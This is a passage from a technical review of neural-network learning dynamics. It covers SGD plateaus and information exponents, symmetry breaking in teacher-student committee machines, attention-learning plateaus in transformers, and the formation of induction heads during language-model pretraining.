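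They write the average loss as a function of m and expand it around m = 0. The information exponent k is the degree of the first non-zero term after the constant. For Gaussian inputs, k can be found by writing f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. The first few after the constant are x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, and k is the lowest degree in the sum, apart from the constant. The function x³ has k = 1 because it correlates with x. Subtracting 3x removes that correlation, so x³ − 3x has k = 3.

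Near m = 0 and without noise, m grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). As with products of weights, growth is exponential for k = 2, while k = 3 brings the much longer wait of da/dt ≈ a². Noise lengthens the wait further because the steps must be small enough that random fluctuations don't obscure the signal. For k = 3, the number of steps rises from order d^1.5 without noise to order d² with it.

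| Information exponent | Examples needed to leave the first plateau, up to further logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| 1 | d |
| 2 | d log d |
| k ≥ 3 | d^(k−1) |

After m reaches any fixed positive level, the rest of the descent takes only about d steps. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues with d = 3,000 and f(x) = x³ − 3x, training stayed on the plateau for almost all of its 90 million examples. Runs that started at m = 0.5 converged within 1.5 million examples. Making the weights larger would not provide this head start, because m depends on their direction, not their size.

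When k is at least 2, the descent therefore takes up a fraction of training that shrinks toward zero as d grows, though this alone doesn't make it a phase transition in the strict sense.

For a single Hermite polynomial of degree k in one direction, leap and information exponent are both k. The information exponent describes the start of training, while leap is also meant to cover later plateaus. For example, two ReLU neurons each have information exponent 1, but *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that their sum has leap 2. The direction midway between the neurons gives a signal immediately, but the direction that separates them gives a weaker one, so training has two stages.

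### Which claims have proofs

The thresholds for the information exponent come from theorems about online SGD. These theorems assume that the weights stay on a sphere, the starting direction correlates positively with θ, and the average loss falls steadily as m rises from 0 to 1. They also require the gradient noise and step size to stay within limits.

The general formula for leap is conjectured to hold for all but exceptional choices of coefficients. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with smooth activation functions. Their targets are nested products in which every new product makes a leap of at least 2. They train the first layer before the second and limit the size of its weights. They proved the separate waiting times only when the leaps get larger during training and the step size is adjusted along the way.

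These theorems only partly cover the worked example with ±1 inputs. An earlier paper by the same three researchers proved that two-layer networks can learn staircase functions on such inputs in about d steps, but the figure of 10,000 steps for x₁x₂x₃ alone is a conjecture. It is supported by a lower bound of order d^leap on the total work needed by algorithms that use only noisy averages of the target multiplied by functions of the inputs. The bound doesn't strictly apply to online SGD, which uses individual examples.

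A network can also find the relevant inputs without fitting the target well. With Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the three inputs of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but had difficulty fitting the terms, and a deeper network did better. The gap between finding the inputs and fitting the target can become much larger when the number of relevant inputs grows with d, a case that the leap conjecture excludes.

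Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) study targets of this kind in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*. One example contains products of pairs of inputs, then products of those pairs, and so on up to the product of all d inputs. Its leap by the definition above is only 2, because the pairs already contain every input, but they prove that constant-depth networks cannot approximate it well, under conditions on their weights and activation functions. A network whose depth grows like log d can learn it efficiently by building each layer's products from those below. Their proof uses a specially designed network trained one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that ordinary training learns the target the same way.

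### How the data can shorten the wait

The long waits depend on seeing each example once and on inputs that carry no hints. Relaxing either condition can remove a plateau.

In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained on x³ − 3x in 5,000 dimensions. Two steps on the same batch of 15,000 examples partly recovered the hidden direction θ, while two steps on fresh batches recovered none of it. The first step stores some information about each example's label in the weights. When the example is reused, the gradient depends on a nonlinear function of its label, which can correlate with θ even if the label itself does not. This disproved a side conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could reduce the number of examples only to about d^(leap/2), but did not affect their main conjecture about online SGD.

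Reusing a batch doesn't help with every target this much. For the target x₁x₂x₃, flipping the signs of both x₁ and x₂ leaves the product unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with x₁. For Gaussian inputs, the theorem of Dandi and colleagues then implies that training on a repeated batch of size proportional to d won't find the relevant inputs in any fixed number of steps.

Biased inputs do help with x₁x₂x₃. If x₂ and x₃ each average 0.5 instead of 0, the average target rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per unit of x₁, however many irrelevant inputs there are. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves that when every input has its own random bias, a two-layer network can learn almost any target with a fixed number of relevant inputs from about d² examples, whatever the target's leap. The proof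 again trains the layers separately. In experiments that trained both layers together on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, the plateaus gradually disappeared as the biases grew. Very small biases help little, and for any particular set of biases, some targets are still hard to learn.

Correlated inputs can help too. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a result for inputs that vary much more along one direction than along the others. If the difference is large enough, learning takes only slightly more than d³ samples, whatever the information exponent. This improves on the online SGD thresholds only for exponents above 4.

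A curriculum, which orders training from easy to hard, can create a similar signal on purpose. The product of several ±1 inputs is called a parity because its sign depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) describes an earlier proof that networks learn parities with less time and data if training starts with examples that contain few −1s. Because most inputs in these examples are +1, each relevant input again correlates with the target.

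For harder parities, changing only the order of the examples may not be enough. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model trained on a curriculum got steadily worse as the parities grew, while one that could also write out intermediate steps stayed nearly perfect through all 20 phases. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a network learned a full parity that direct training had failed to teach. It first received the parities of subsets of the relevant inputs as hints, which were then removed during training.

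Easy examples can help even when they are mixed with hard ones from the start of training. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a task in which a transformer must apply k reorderings given in the prompt, alternating with k hidden ones that it has to learn. They prove that any learner in a broad class used to model gradient descent needs a number of queries or examples exponential in k if it trains on hard examples alone. When the data includes shorter versions of the task, gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples, whether the versions are presented in order of length or mixed throughout training.

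Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observed the same effect in ordinary end-to-end training. They trained networks to learn a parity of 16 inputs. When the data also contained the parities of four groups of four of those inputs, 27 of 40 networks learned the full parity within two billion examples, compared with none of 40 when it didn't. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. Language models train on a broad mixture of text that probably contains the easier parts of many skills, so the longest waits in this theory are better treated as worst cases than as forecasts for such models.

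## Symmetry breaking in statistical-physics models of learning

Plateaus can also come from symmetry. The hidden units of a layer are interchangeable, since swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Identical units receive identical gradients, so a network whose units have all learned the same thing can't improve further until small differences between them grow. Physicists worked out this mechanism in the 1990s, in models simple enough to solve.

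### Teachers, students and overlaps

In the teacher-student setting, a fixed teacher network labels random inputs, and a student network trains on these examples. The experimenter knows the teacher's weights, so they can directly measure how close the student's weights are to them. The standard model is the soft committee machine, a two-layer network that passes each hidden unit's input through a smooth function and adds up the results. Training changes only the first layer.

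Suppose the inputs have N coordinates. Student unit i has the weight vector Jᵢ, and teacher unit n has the weight vector Bₙ. The overlaps are the dot products

Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ and Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ

R measures how well a student unit has aligned with a teacher unit, and Q measures the student units' lengths and their similarity to one another. A student with three hidden units and a million inputs has three million weights, but if the teacher also has three units, there are only nine values of R and six different values of Q.

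When N is large, the average error on new inputs depends only on these few numbers, the overlaps. Each hidden unit receives a sum of N random terms, so the inputs to all the hidden units together follow a Gaussian distribution. The overlaps are the variances and covariances of that distribution, so they determine it. One training example changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/N, so the random part of the changes averages out over many examples. In the limit of infinite N, the overlaps follow ordinary differential equations in which time is α, the number of examples seen divided by N.

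In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla (1995) derived these equations for any number of hidden units, building on Biehl and Schwarze's earlier study of the same machine under online SGD.

### The symmetric plateau

In one of Saad and Solla's examples, a student with three units learned from a teacher with three units. Each student unit soon aligned equally with all the teacher's units, and the error stopped falling. After a long plateau, each student unit began to align with one teacher unit and lost its overlap with the others, and the error then fell to zero. Physicists call this second stage specialization.

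In the two-unit case, let the teacher's vectors be perpendicular and have length 1. For small learning rates, all four student-teacher overlaps on the plateau equal 1/√6, or about 0.41, so both student vectors point midway between the teacher's. The error is 0.0116, or 3.5% of the error of a student with all its weights at zero, so most of the reduction in error happens before any unit specializes.

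Now let R be each student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, and S its overlap with the other one. The sum R + S is stable at its plateau value. The difference D = R − S is not. Exchanging the two student units turns D into −D without changing the output, so the error can depend only on D². Expanding Saad and Solla's error formula around the plateau gives

error ≈ 0.0116 − 0.033D²

The symmetric state is thus a saddle point, with the error falling on both sides of D = 0. Gradient descent with a small learning rate η then follows

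dD/dα = ηD/15.2

and D grows exponentially from its initial value D₀. The plateau ends when D gets close to 1, which takes about

α ≈ (15.2/η) ln(1/D₀)

With η = 0.1, the plateau lasts about 2,100 examples per input coordinate when the initial difference is 10⁻⁶ and about 4,200 when it is 10⁻¹². For most of that time, the growth of D barely changes the error. When D reaches 0.1, the error has fallen by only 3% of its plateau value, and D then approaches 1 within about 350 more examples per coordinate.

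Random vectors in N dimensions have overlaps of order 1/√N, so ln(1/D₀) is about half of ln N. Increasing N from ten thousand to a hundred million only doubles the length of the plateau in α. The drop becomes sharper relative to the plateau as N grows, but very slowly.

Width matters more, and *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that the plateau lengthens in proportion to the number of student units when the teacher stays the same. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) let the width k of both networks grow in proportion to the number of inputs N. Their student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, while its overlap with any single teacher unit stays tiny. Specialization takes on the order of kʳ/(log k)ʳ⁻² examples, where r is the lowest degree above two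 in the activation function's Hermite expansion (4 for ReLU). In a narrow network, the number of examples needed grows only as N log N.

### Transitions in the amount of data

The online student has an unlimited supply of examples, so whether it has left the plateau depends on how long it has trained. Equilibrium theories instead describe the typical solution once noisy training on a fixed set of examples has settled. Their control parameter is the number of examples per weight.

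The classic first-order transition occurs in the binary perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum whose weights are each +1 or −1. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so a student needs at least one example per weight to identify the teacher. The error on new inputs drops abruptly to zero slightly above that bound, at about 1.249 examples per weight according to *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) and 1.245 according to *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022).

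The jump happens because near-copies of the teacher still make many errors. A student that differs from the teacher in just one of 10,000 weights misclassifies 0.64% of inputs, or about 80 out of 12,500 training examples. The data therefore rule out near-copies early, and the students that still fit every example are far from the teacher. More examples reduce their number until only the teacher is left. The jump depends on restricting each weight to two values. When the teacher's weights are instead a mixture of zeros and Gaussian values, the best achievable error falls smoothly.

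*The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* notes that, beyond the transition, search algorithms may not find the solution even when only one fits the data. The poorly generalizing state remains metastable (stable against small changes) up to 1.492 examples per weight. The 2022 work on continual learning avoided the discontinuity by training a probability for each weight instead of the weight itself. Gradient descent then reached perfect generalization through a continuous transition at about 1.7 examples per weight. The type of transition can therefore depend on the training method as well as the task.

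Committee machines also specialize as the number of training examples grows. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, calculated when this happens for very noisy training. Their control parameter is the number of examples per weight multiplied by a small factor that reflects the noise, so the actual number of examples per weight is much larger than the parameter's value.

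| Hidden units | Type | Specialized solution appears | It becomes the favoured one | Unspecialized solution loses stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second-order | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | First-order | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| K, very large | First-order | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

With two units, exchanging R and S leaves the problem unchanged, so only even powers of D can appear, and D grows continuously from zero. With three or more units this exchange is no longer a symmetry, and D can jump.

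Biehl and colleagues regard these transitions as counterparts of the online plateaus because the same symmetry underlies both. However, the unspecialized state is a saddle in online learning, while in equilibrium it can be stable. This is because unspecialized weight settings far outnumber specialized ones, and with little data their number outweighs their higher error.

The behavior of very wide networks is less clear. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, found a continuous transition for ReLU units that disappears when the teacher's width is a sizeable fraction of the input dimension. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports an error that stays constant and then drops suddenly at specialization. The second result seems more reliable on this point because it traces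 the drop to higher-order terms in the teacher's function, whereas Afanah and Rosenow's approximation keeps only terms up to second order in the overlaps.

### Reading by position or by meaning

An attention head can attend to tokens based on their position or their content. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) built a teacher that mixes the two. Their student is a single softmax attention layer with one trainable vector. The overlap m measures this vector's alignment with the positional encoding, and θ measures its alignment with the teacher's content vector.

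The training loss has two relevant minima. At the positional minimum, m is positive and θ is zero; at the semantic minimum, θ is positive and m is zero. When the number of examples per embedding dimension passes a critical value, the lowest minimum switches from positional to semantic, as in a first-order transition. A larger share of positional attention in the teacher makes the content harder to detect and generally raises the critical value.

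Below the transition, a linear layer that can use only positions outperformed the attention layer. The attention layer outperformed it only after the semantic minimum had become the lower one, and in some cases needed even more data.

Experiments with 1,000-dimensional tokens closely matched the theory, but Cui and colleagues started gradient descent near the minimum they wanted to reach. For the semantic minimum, they started from the teacher's weights. From random weights, training could end in either minimum or get stuck somewhere else. Their theory shows which solution is best for a given amount of data but does not predict which one training will reach.

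Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) analyzed the missing dynamics for online learning in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*. Most of the training steps go into escaping a saddle near the random start. The weights then align with the content direction, the positional encoding or both, and training can't always separate the two. By their measure, adding positional encodings never makes the escape harder and can make it faster.

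Training and equilibrium agreed better in Lavie and colleagues' copying task. They confirmed the transition they had predicted both by sampling from the Bayesian posterior and by ordinary training with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

### When training and the posterior disagree

In the toy model of superposition, one kind of transition can occur without the other. Chen and colleagues found that the posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons as the amount of data grew, but they never saw this transition during training. The pentagon solution represents five of the six features, while the hexagon represents all six.

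| Solution | Loss L | Complexity λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon has a higher complexity λ, the local learning coefficient, because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free: the two weights and the bias of the feature the pentagon ignores. Each adds one half to λ. The posterior favours the hexagon once its advantage in loss, 0.02055n, exceeds its extra complexity penalty, 1.5 log n. With these two terms alone, the switch occurs at about 445 examples. Including a constant term moves it to 600, as Chen and colleagues predict.

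Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, well past that point, and in some runs the solution changed from a square to a pentagon. They suggest that a transition like the next one can fail to occur during training if the two solutions are far apart or separated by a barrier, though they don't rule out that it occurs rarely.

A more specific reason the pentagon may be hard to leave is that three of its numbers, the ignored feature's bias and two weights, are free to vary. While the bias is negative and the weights are small, the corresponding output is zero for every input, so small changes to these numbers don't affect the loss and gradient descent doesn't change them. This freedom is also what makes the pentagon simple in the Bayesian sense.

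### Finite networks that have not settled

Real networks also have interchangeable hidden units and attention heads, so they can have symmetric plateaus. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* reports that equilibrium theory quantitatively describes the plateaus of soft-committee machines trained by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set, provided the learning rate is small enough.

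Specialization can also be less clear-cut than in the solved examples. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) shows that when a ReLU student has more units than its teacher, all of its units can still overlap somewhat with teacher units at the end of training.

The data affect how noticeable a plateau is. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) found that smaller inputs made the plateau longer but also lower. The paper therefore questions the claim that training on MNIST images has no plateaus, since they might be too long and low to notice.

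Natural data also vary much more along some directions than along others. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) models this with variances that follow a power law. Some quantities that describe the system then fluctuate however large N is, so the plateau's length and height can differ between random initializations. In that case, even a very large network would not have a single predictable transition time.

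A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sharp transitions. Nguyen (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studies wide teacher networks whose feature strengths follow a power law with exponent β. The amount of data limits how many features a student network can learn, and it learns them one after another, each at a sharp threshold. Yet the best achievable error falls smoothly as a power of the number of examples n, with exponent 1/(2β) − 1. For β = 1, four times as much data halves the error.

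## Loss plateaus when transformers learn structured tasks

Unlike most of the solvable networks above, a transformer has to find the tokens that the answer depends on. In many small tasks, researchers know which tokens those are, so they can measure how well the model attends to them while the loss is still flat. They can also correct its attention and see whether the plateau ends sooner.

### Inside one plateau

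In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on several tasks of this kind. In their main example, the model reads 16 numbers, then outputs the first one followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. If the input begins 3, 5, 16, 2, the correct output begins 3, 8, 4, 1. The transformer has one layer and one head. Every training step uses 256 new sequences, so the model has no fixed training set to memorize, and the plateau can't be the delay seen in grokking.

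The loss barely moves between about steps 50 and 150, then drops quickly. During the plateau, the model copies the first number correctly but gets most of the sums wrong. Other tasks also had partial solutions:

| Task | Required output | What the model produces on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | Sum of all numbers so far, modulo 17 | The first number correctly |
| Permutation | 16 tokens, reordered as the prompt specifies | The right tokens in the wrong order |
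| Addition | Sum of two numbers of up to four digits | The leading digit (the final carry) correctly |
| Histogram | How often each input token occurs | Almost entirely repeated tokens |

Plateaus were very short when the model only had to copy or reverse its input.

The wrong answers were also repetitive. Within about 50 training steps on the moving-sum task, roughly 80% of neighbouring outputs were identical, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The hidden states, the network's internal lists of numbers for each position, had become nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose to about 0.95 across all output positions except the first. Gopalani and Hu call these two effects repetition bias and representation collapse. Neither was present before training, and the collapse appeared in the hidden states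 after the attention layer but not in those before it.

In the running-total task, neighbouring outputs in the data always differ, yet the model still used only a few distinct tokens during the plateau, so it does not simply pick up this repetition from its data. When Gopalani and Hu trained a model to repeat the first input at every position, the loss had no noticeable plateau. They conclude that repetition is easy for transformers to learn, which is probably why they learn it first.

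Attention improved more gradually than the loss. The share of attention on the correct positions rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training, and part of that rise happened while the loss was almost flat.

### Correcting the attention

Gopalani and Hu then intervened on the moving-sum model. In some runs, they multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant. In others, they froze parts taken from a fully trained model and trained the rest from scratch.

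| Intervention | Plateau | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Reaches 0.95 |
| Multiply correct attention by 10 | Shorter | Peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Multiply correct attention by 0.5 or 0.2 | Much longer | Stays high for longer |
| Freeze trained embeddings and attention pattern | No significant plateau | Reaches about 0.45 |
| Also freeze the rest of the attention layer | No significant plateau | Reaches about 0.15 |
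| Freeze the trained MLP, or the embeddings and output layer | Still significant | Still collapses |

The MLP is the block that processes each position separately. The last row shows that a component does not remove the plateau just by being trained. It also makes it unlikely that the embeddings explain why the frozen attention pattern succeeds.

The plateau also appeared with more layers, more heads, other widths and plain gradient descent. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention to exclude one known cause of slow learning, the tiny gradients that softmax can produce. The plateau occurred even with linear attention and was longer with softmax, so softmax can contribute to the delay but isn't necessary for it.

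They found the same collapse very early in the pretraining of language models. They gave 100 science questions to checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, and had each checkpoint generate eight tokens per question. In four models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, average similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 at initialization to above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, to 0.43 by step 600. These experiments did not intervene on attention, so they do not establish what causes the collapse in language models. The collapse also ends too early to explain plateaus thousands of steps later.

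### Why longer contexts mean longer waits

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) answer this for a simpler task in *The emergence of sparse attention*. The model receives T random d-dimensional vectors and must output the last one multiplied by a fixed matrix W*. It has to learn both the matrix and to attend to the last vector. It has one attention score for each position, and its attention starts out uniform.

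Under gradient flow, two numbers describe the whole model. One is w, which measures how far the model's matrix has moved towards W*. The other is Δa, the attention score of the last position minus that of any other. Both start at zero, and at first they follow

dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa)/(T√d) and dΔa/dt ≈ w/(T√d)

The attention score can't change while w is zero, because the output doesn't yet depend on where the model attends. The matrix can learn from the start, but slowly, because attention passes on only 1/T of the relevant vector. When w has reached 0.1, Δa is only about 0.005. The matrix and the attention score then speed up each other's learning, much as in the products of weights described earlier.

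The time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε is approximately

t ≈ (T√d/2) ln(2εT√d)

In simulations, the plateau length was close to 1.5 × T^0.99 × d^0.49, where T is the context length and d is the dimension, so the logarithm made little difference over the range tested. Doubling the context length or quadrupling the dimension roughly doubles the plateau length.

The exponents change in more realistic models. For a two-layer transformer trained with Adam on a task where the relevant position varied and was identified by a marker, the plateau grew like T^0.80 × d^1.29. Zucchet and colleagues also tested associative recall, in which the prompt lists pairs of tokens and the model must give the partner of one of them. The plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. They suggest that the exponent is so high because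 two attention layers must learn their patterns together. Both layers learned them in a single transition. The theory is therefore a good guide to which factors lengthen a plateau, but not to how much they lengthen it.

### How repetition shortens the wait

If the relevant vector appears B times in a context, it initially gets B times as much attention, and the plateau becomes about B times shorter. In the two-layer transformer, the plateau shortened by a factor of B^0.80.

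Repetition across examples works differently. Suppose that in a fraction p of the examples the relevant vector is always the same one. The model quickly learns what to do with that vector, which gives attention a signal, and better attention then helps with all the other vectors. The predicted plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, repeating one vector in a quarter of the examples roughly halves the wait, while repeating it in a tenth shortens the wait by only about 17%. The benefit also appears on test data without repetition, but it is temporary because the model takes longer to learn the rarer directions.

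In associative recall, repetition within the context made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across examples made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition taught the model shortcuts. For example, if the queried token appears several times in the prompt, the model can often answer correctly by choosing the partner token that appears most often, but this fails when nothing repeats.

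### Tasks with several plateaus

Some tasks have partial solutions good enough to produce their own plateaus. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each token's probability depends only on the previous token. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the context.

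The model went through three stages, first giving every token the same probability, then predicting from how often each token had appeared, and finally from how often each token had followed the current one. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B, that are equally common, and that 8 of the 10 earlier As were followed by B. After another A, a model that counts single tokens gives B a probability of about 0.5, while the best estimate from pairs is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. On the long plateau, the model's loss and predictions matched those of single-token counting. Transformers with one layer never reached the third stage. When each token depended on the previous two, a larger model went through four stages.

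The single-token solution seems to delay the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained on chains for which single-token counts carry no information, the model learned pair counts much faster and without a long plateau, even when they tested it on the original mix of chains. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that the delay occurs because the gradient at first pushes the first layer to attend to the current token, which suits single-token counting, and gives it a clear signal to look one token back only after the second layer has begun to learn. With staircase functions, by contrast, learning an easy term makes the next one detectable.

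Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, limited training to a fixed set of chains. With many chains, the model's shift from single-token to pair information was again abrupt, and its timing didn't depend on the number of chains. With few chains, the model learned to identify which chain generated its input, and the shift was gradual.

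A transformer with only one attention layer can go through several loss plateaus. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) used sequences in which three groups of earlier positions influence the next token to different degrees. By step 60, all three heads attended to the most influential group. One head had moved to the second group by step 300, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Heads that were initialized identically learned only the first pattern, which suggests symmetry breaking like that seen in committee machines.

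In *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), the model has to work out which task it is doing. There are three tasks, each of which assigns labels to the same 64 classes of items in its own way. The prompt shows four labelled items from one task and asks for the label of another item. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this in three stages:

| Stage | Information used | Accuracy |
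|---|---|---|
| 1 | The queried item only | 30–40% |
| 2 | The queried item and the labels in the prompt | About 75% |
| 3 | Which label belongs to which item | 100% |

Labels help even without their items because they can rule out answers. If there are two tasks and neither uses a label twice, the queried item has two possible labels, and when one of them belongs to another item in the prompt, the answer must be the other. Minegishi and colleagues calculate that this strategy is 79% accurate with 8 classes and 56% with 32, compared with 50% for guessing. The advantage shrinks as classes are added, and in the three-task experiments with 128 or more classes, the model skipped the second stage.

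### Is finding the right tokens the bottleneck?

Gopalani and Hu conclude that learning the attention pattern is a major bottleneck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, reach the same conclusion after inserting later attention patterns into earlier Pythia checkpoints. But learning attention also depends on the rest of the network. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study a model that must detect whether a sequence contains a particular symbol without being told in advance which one. They prove that taking one gradient step on attention that starts uniform, then fully training the output layer, fails for at least one choice of symbol. The same procedure works if it begins with one gradient step on the output layer.

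The full equations of Zucchet and colleagues show that these results are compatible. If attention is correct from the start, w follows dw/dt = (√d − w)/d, so it grows fastest at the beginning and there is no plateau. If the matrix is correct from the start, the share of attention on the relevant vector, α, approximately follows dα/dt = α². It starts at 1/T and stays small until about t = T, which still produces a plateau, though one roughly a tenth as long as normal when d = 64. Starting with trained attention can therefore remove the plateau, while starting with trained output weights only shortens it, even though the output weights have to move first in normal training.

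The multiplication experiments are harder to interpret. Multiplying the correct attention by 10 also sends more of the relevant information to the later layers, which then also learn faster, much as they would if the relevant tokens appeared ten times. We would therefore expect a shorter plateau whether the limit is attention itself or the weak signal reaching the output weights. The frozen-component experiments are better evidence because they compare one part of the network with another.

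Representation collapse is a weaker candidate for the cause. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a synthetic task without attention, ordinary training and an alternative method had plateaus of similar length, although only the alternative produced a full collapse. Gopalani and Hu's interventions changed attention and collapse together, so they can't show that collapse prolongs the plateau.

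Saddle points could explain both the plateau and the attention bottleneck. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, analyze a one-layer transformer with very small starting weights. Its embeddings and output weights first line up along a single direction while its attention hardly changes. The model then approaches a saddle point that it can leave only by changing its attention. This would explain the parallel hidden states and the delay in learning attention, but it does not fit the moving-sum model well, because there the hidden states became parallel only after the attention layer. That model also has only one head, so symmetry between heads can't be the general cause either.

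Attention can also change without a visible jump in accuracy. When Minegishi and colleagues gave their model two heads, one learned to use the whole prompt while the other relied on the queried item. Accuracy rose smoothly, although the attention patterns shifted during training.

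## Skills that appear suddenly in language-model pretraining

Language models acquire most of their skills in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict a very large collection of text. Predicting this text takes so many skills that a sudden gain in one rarely shows in the average loss. The best-known exception is the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which models gain when they form induction heads.

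### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions someone called Kovalski and later begins the name again:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Ko | val | ski | met | Ko |

An induction head predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Researchers write this as A B … A → B. Here A is "Ko" and B is "val", so the model should predict "val" after position 5.

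The rule needs two attention heads in different layers. A head computes a query from the current position and compares it with a key from each position so far. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query and copies information from them.

The previous-token head is in the earlier layer. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current position. Position 2 then holds information about both its own token, "val", and the token before it, "Ko".

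The induction head, in a later layer, compares its query with keys made from the information that the previous-token head copied. At position 5 the query is "Ko", which matches the key at position 2, so the head reads "val" there and raises the probability of "val" as the next token.

One ordinary attention layer can't do this because, without the copied information, the key at position 2 depends only on "val", and nothing marks it as following "Ko". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text.

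### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. They measured how much the models benefited from in-context learning (using information in the prompt without changing the weights) by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th.

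Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. For the largest models, the window came 1–2% of the way through training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads form.

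One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

The change in predictions also fitted the rule. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The bump did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings, and it also appeared when Olsson and colleagues trained small models on books alone. But they trained each model only once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so their results provide little evidence of how much the timing varies by chance.

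### Causal and correlational evidence

To test whether induction heads cause the gain, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the token before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Training sets σ(α), a number between 0 and 1. In the Kovalski example, the key at position 2 now contains "Ko" from the start, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that the gain comes from looking up what followed an earlier token, though the change could also help other circuits that use the preceding token.

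They also removed single heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their larger models, and they rated their evidence accordingly:

| Models | Induction heads do some in-context learning | Induction heads do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
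| Small, with MLP blocks | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

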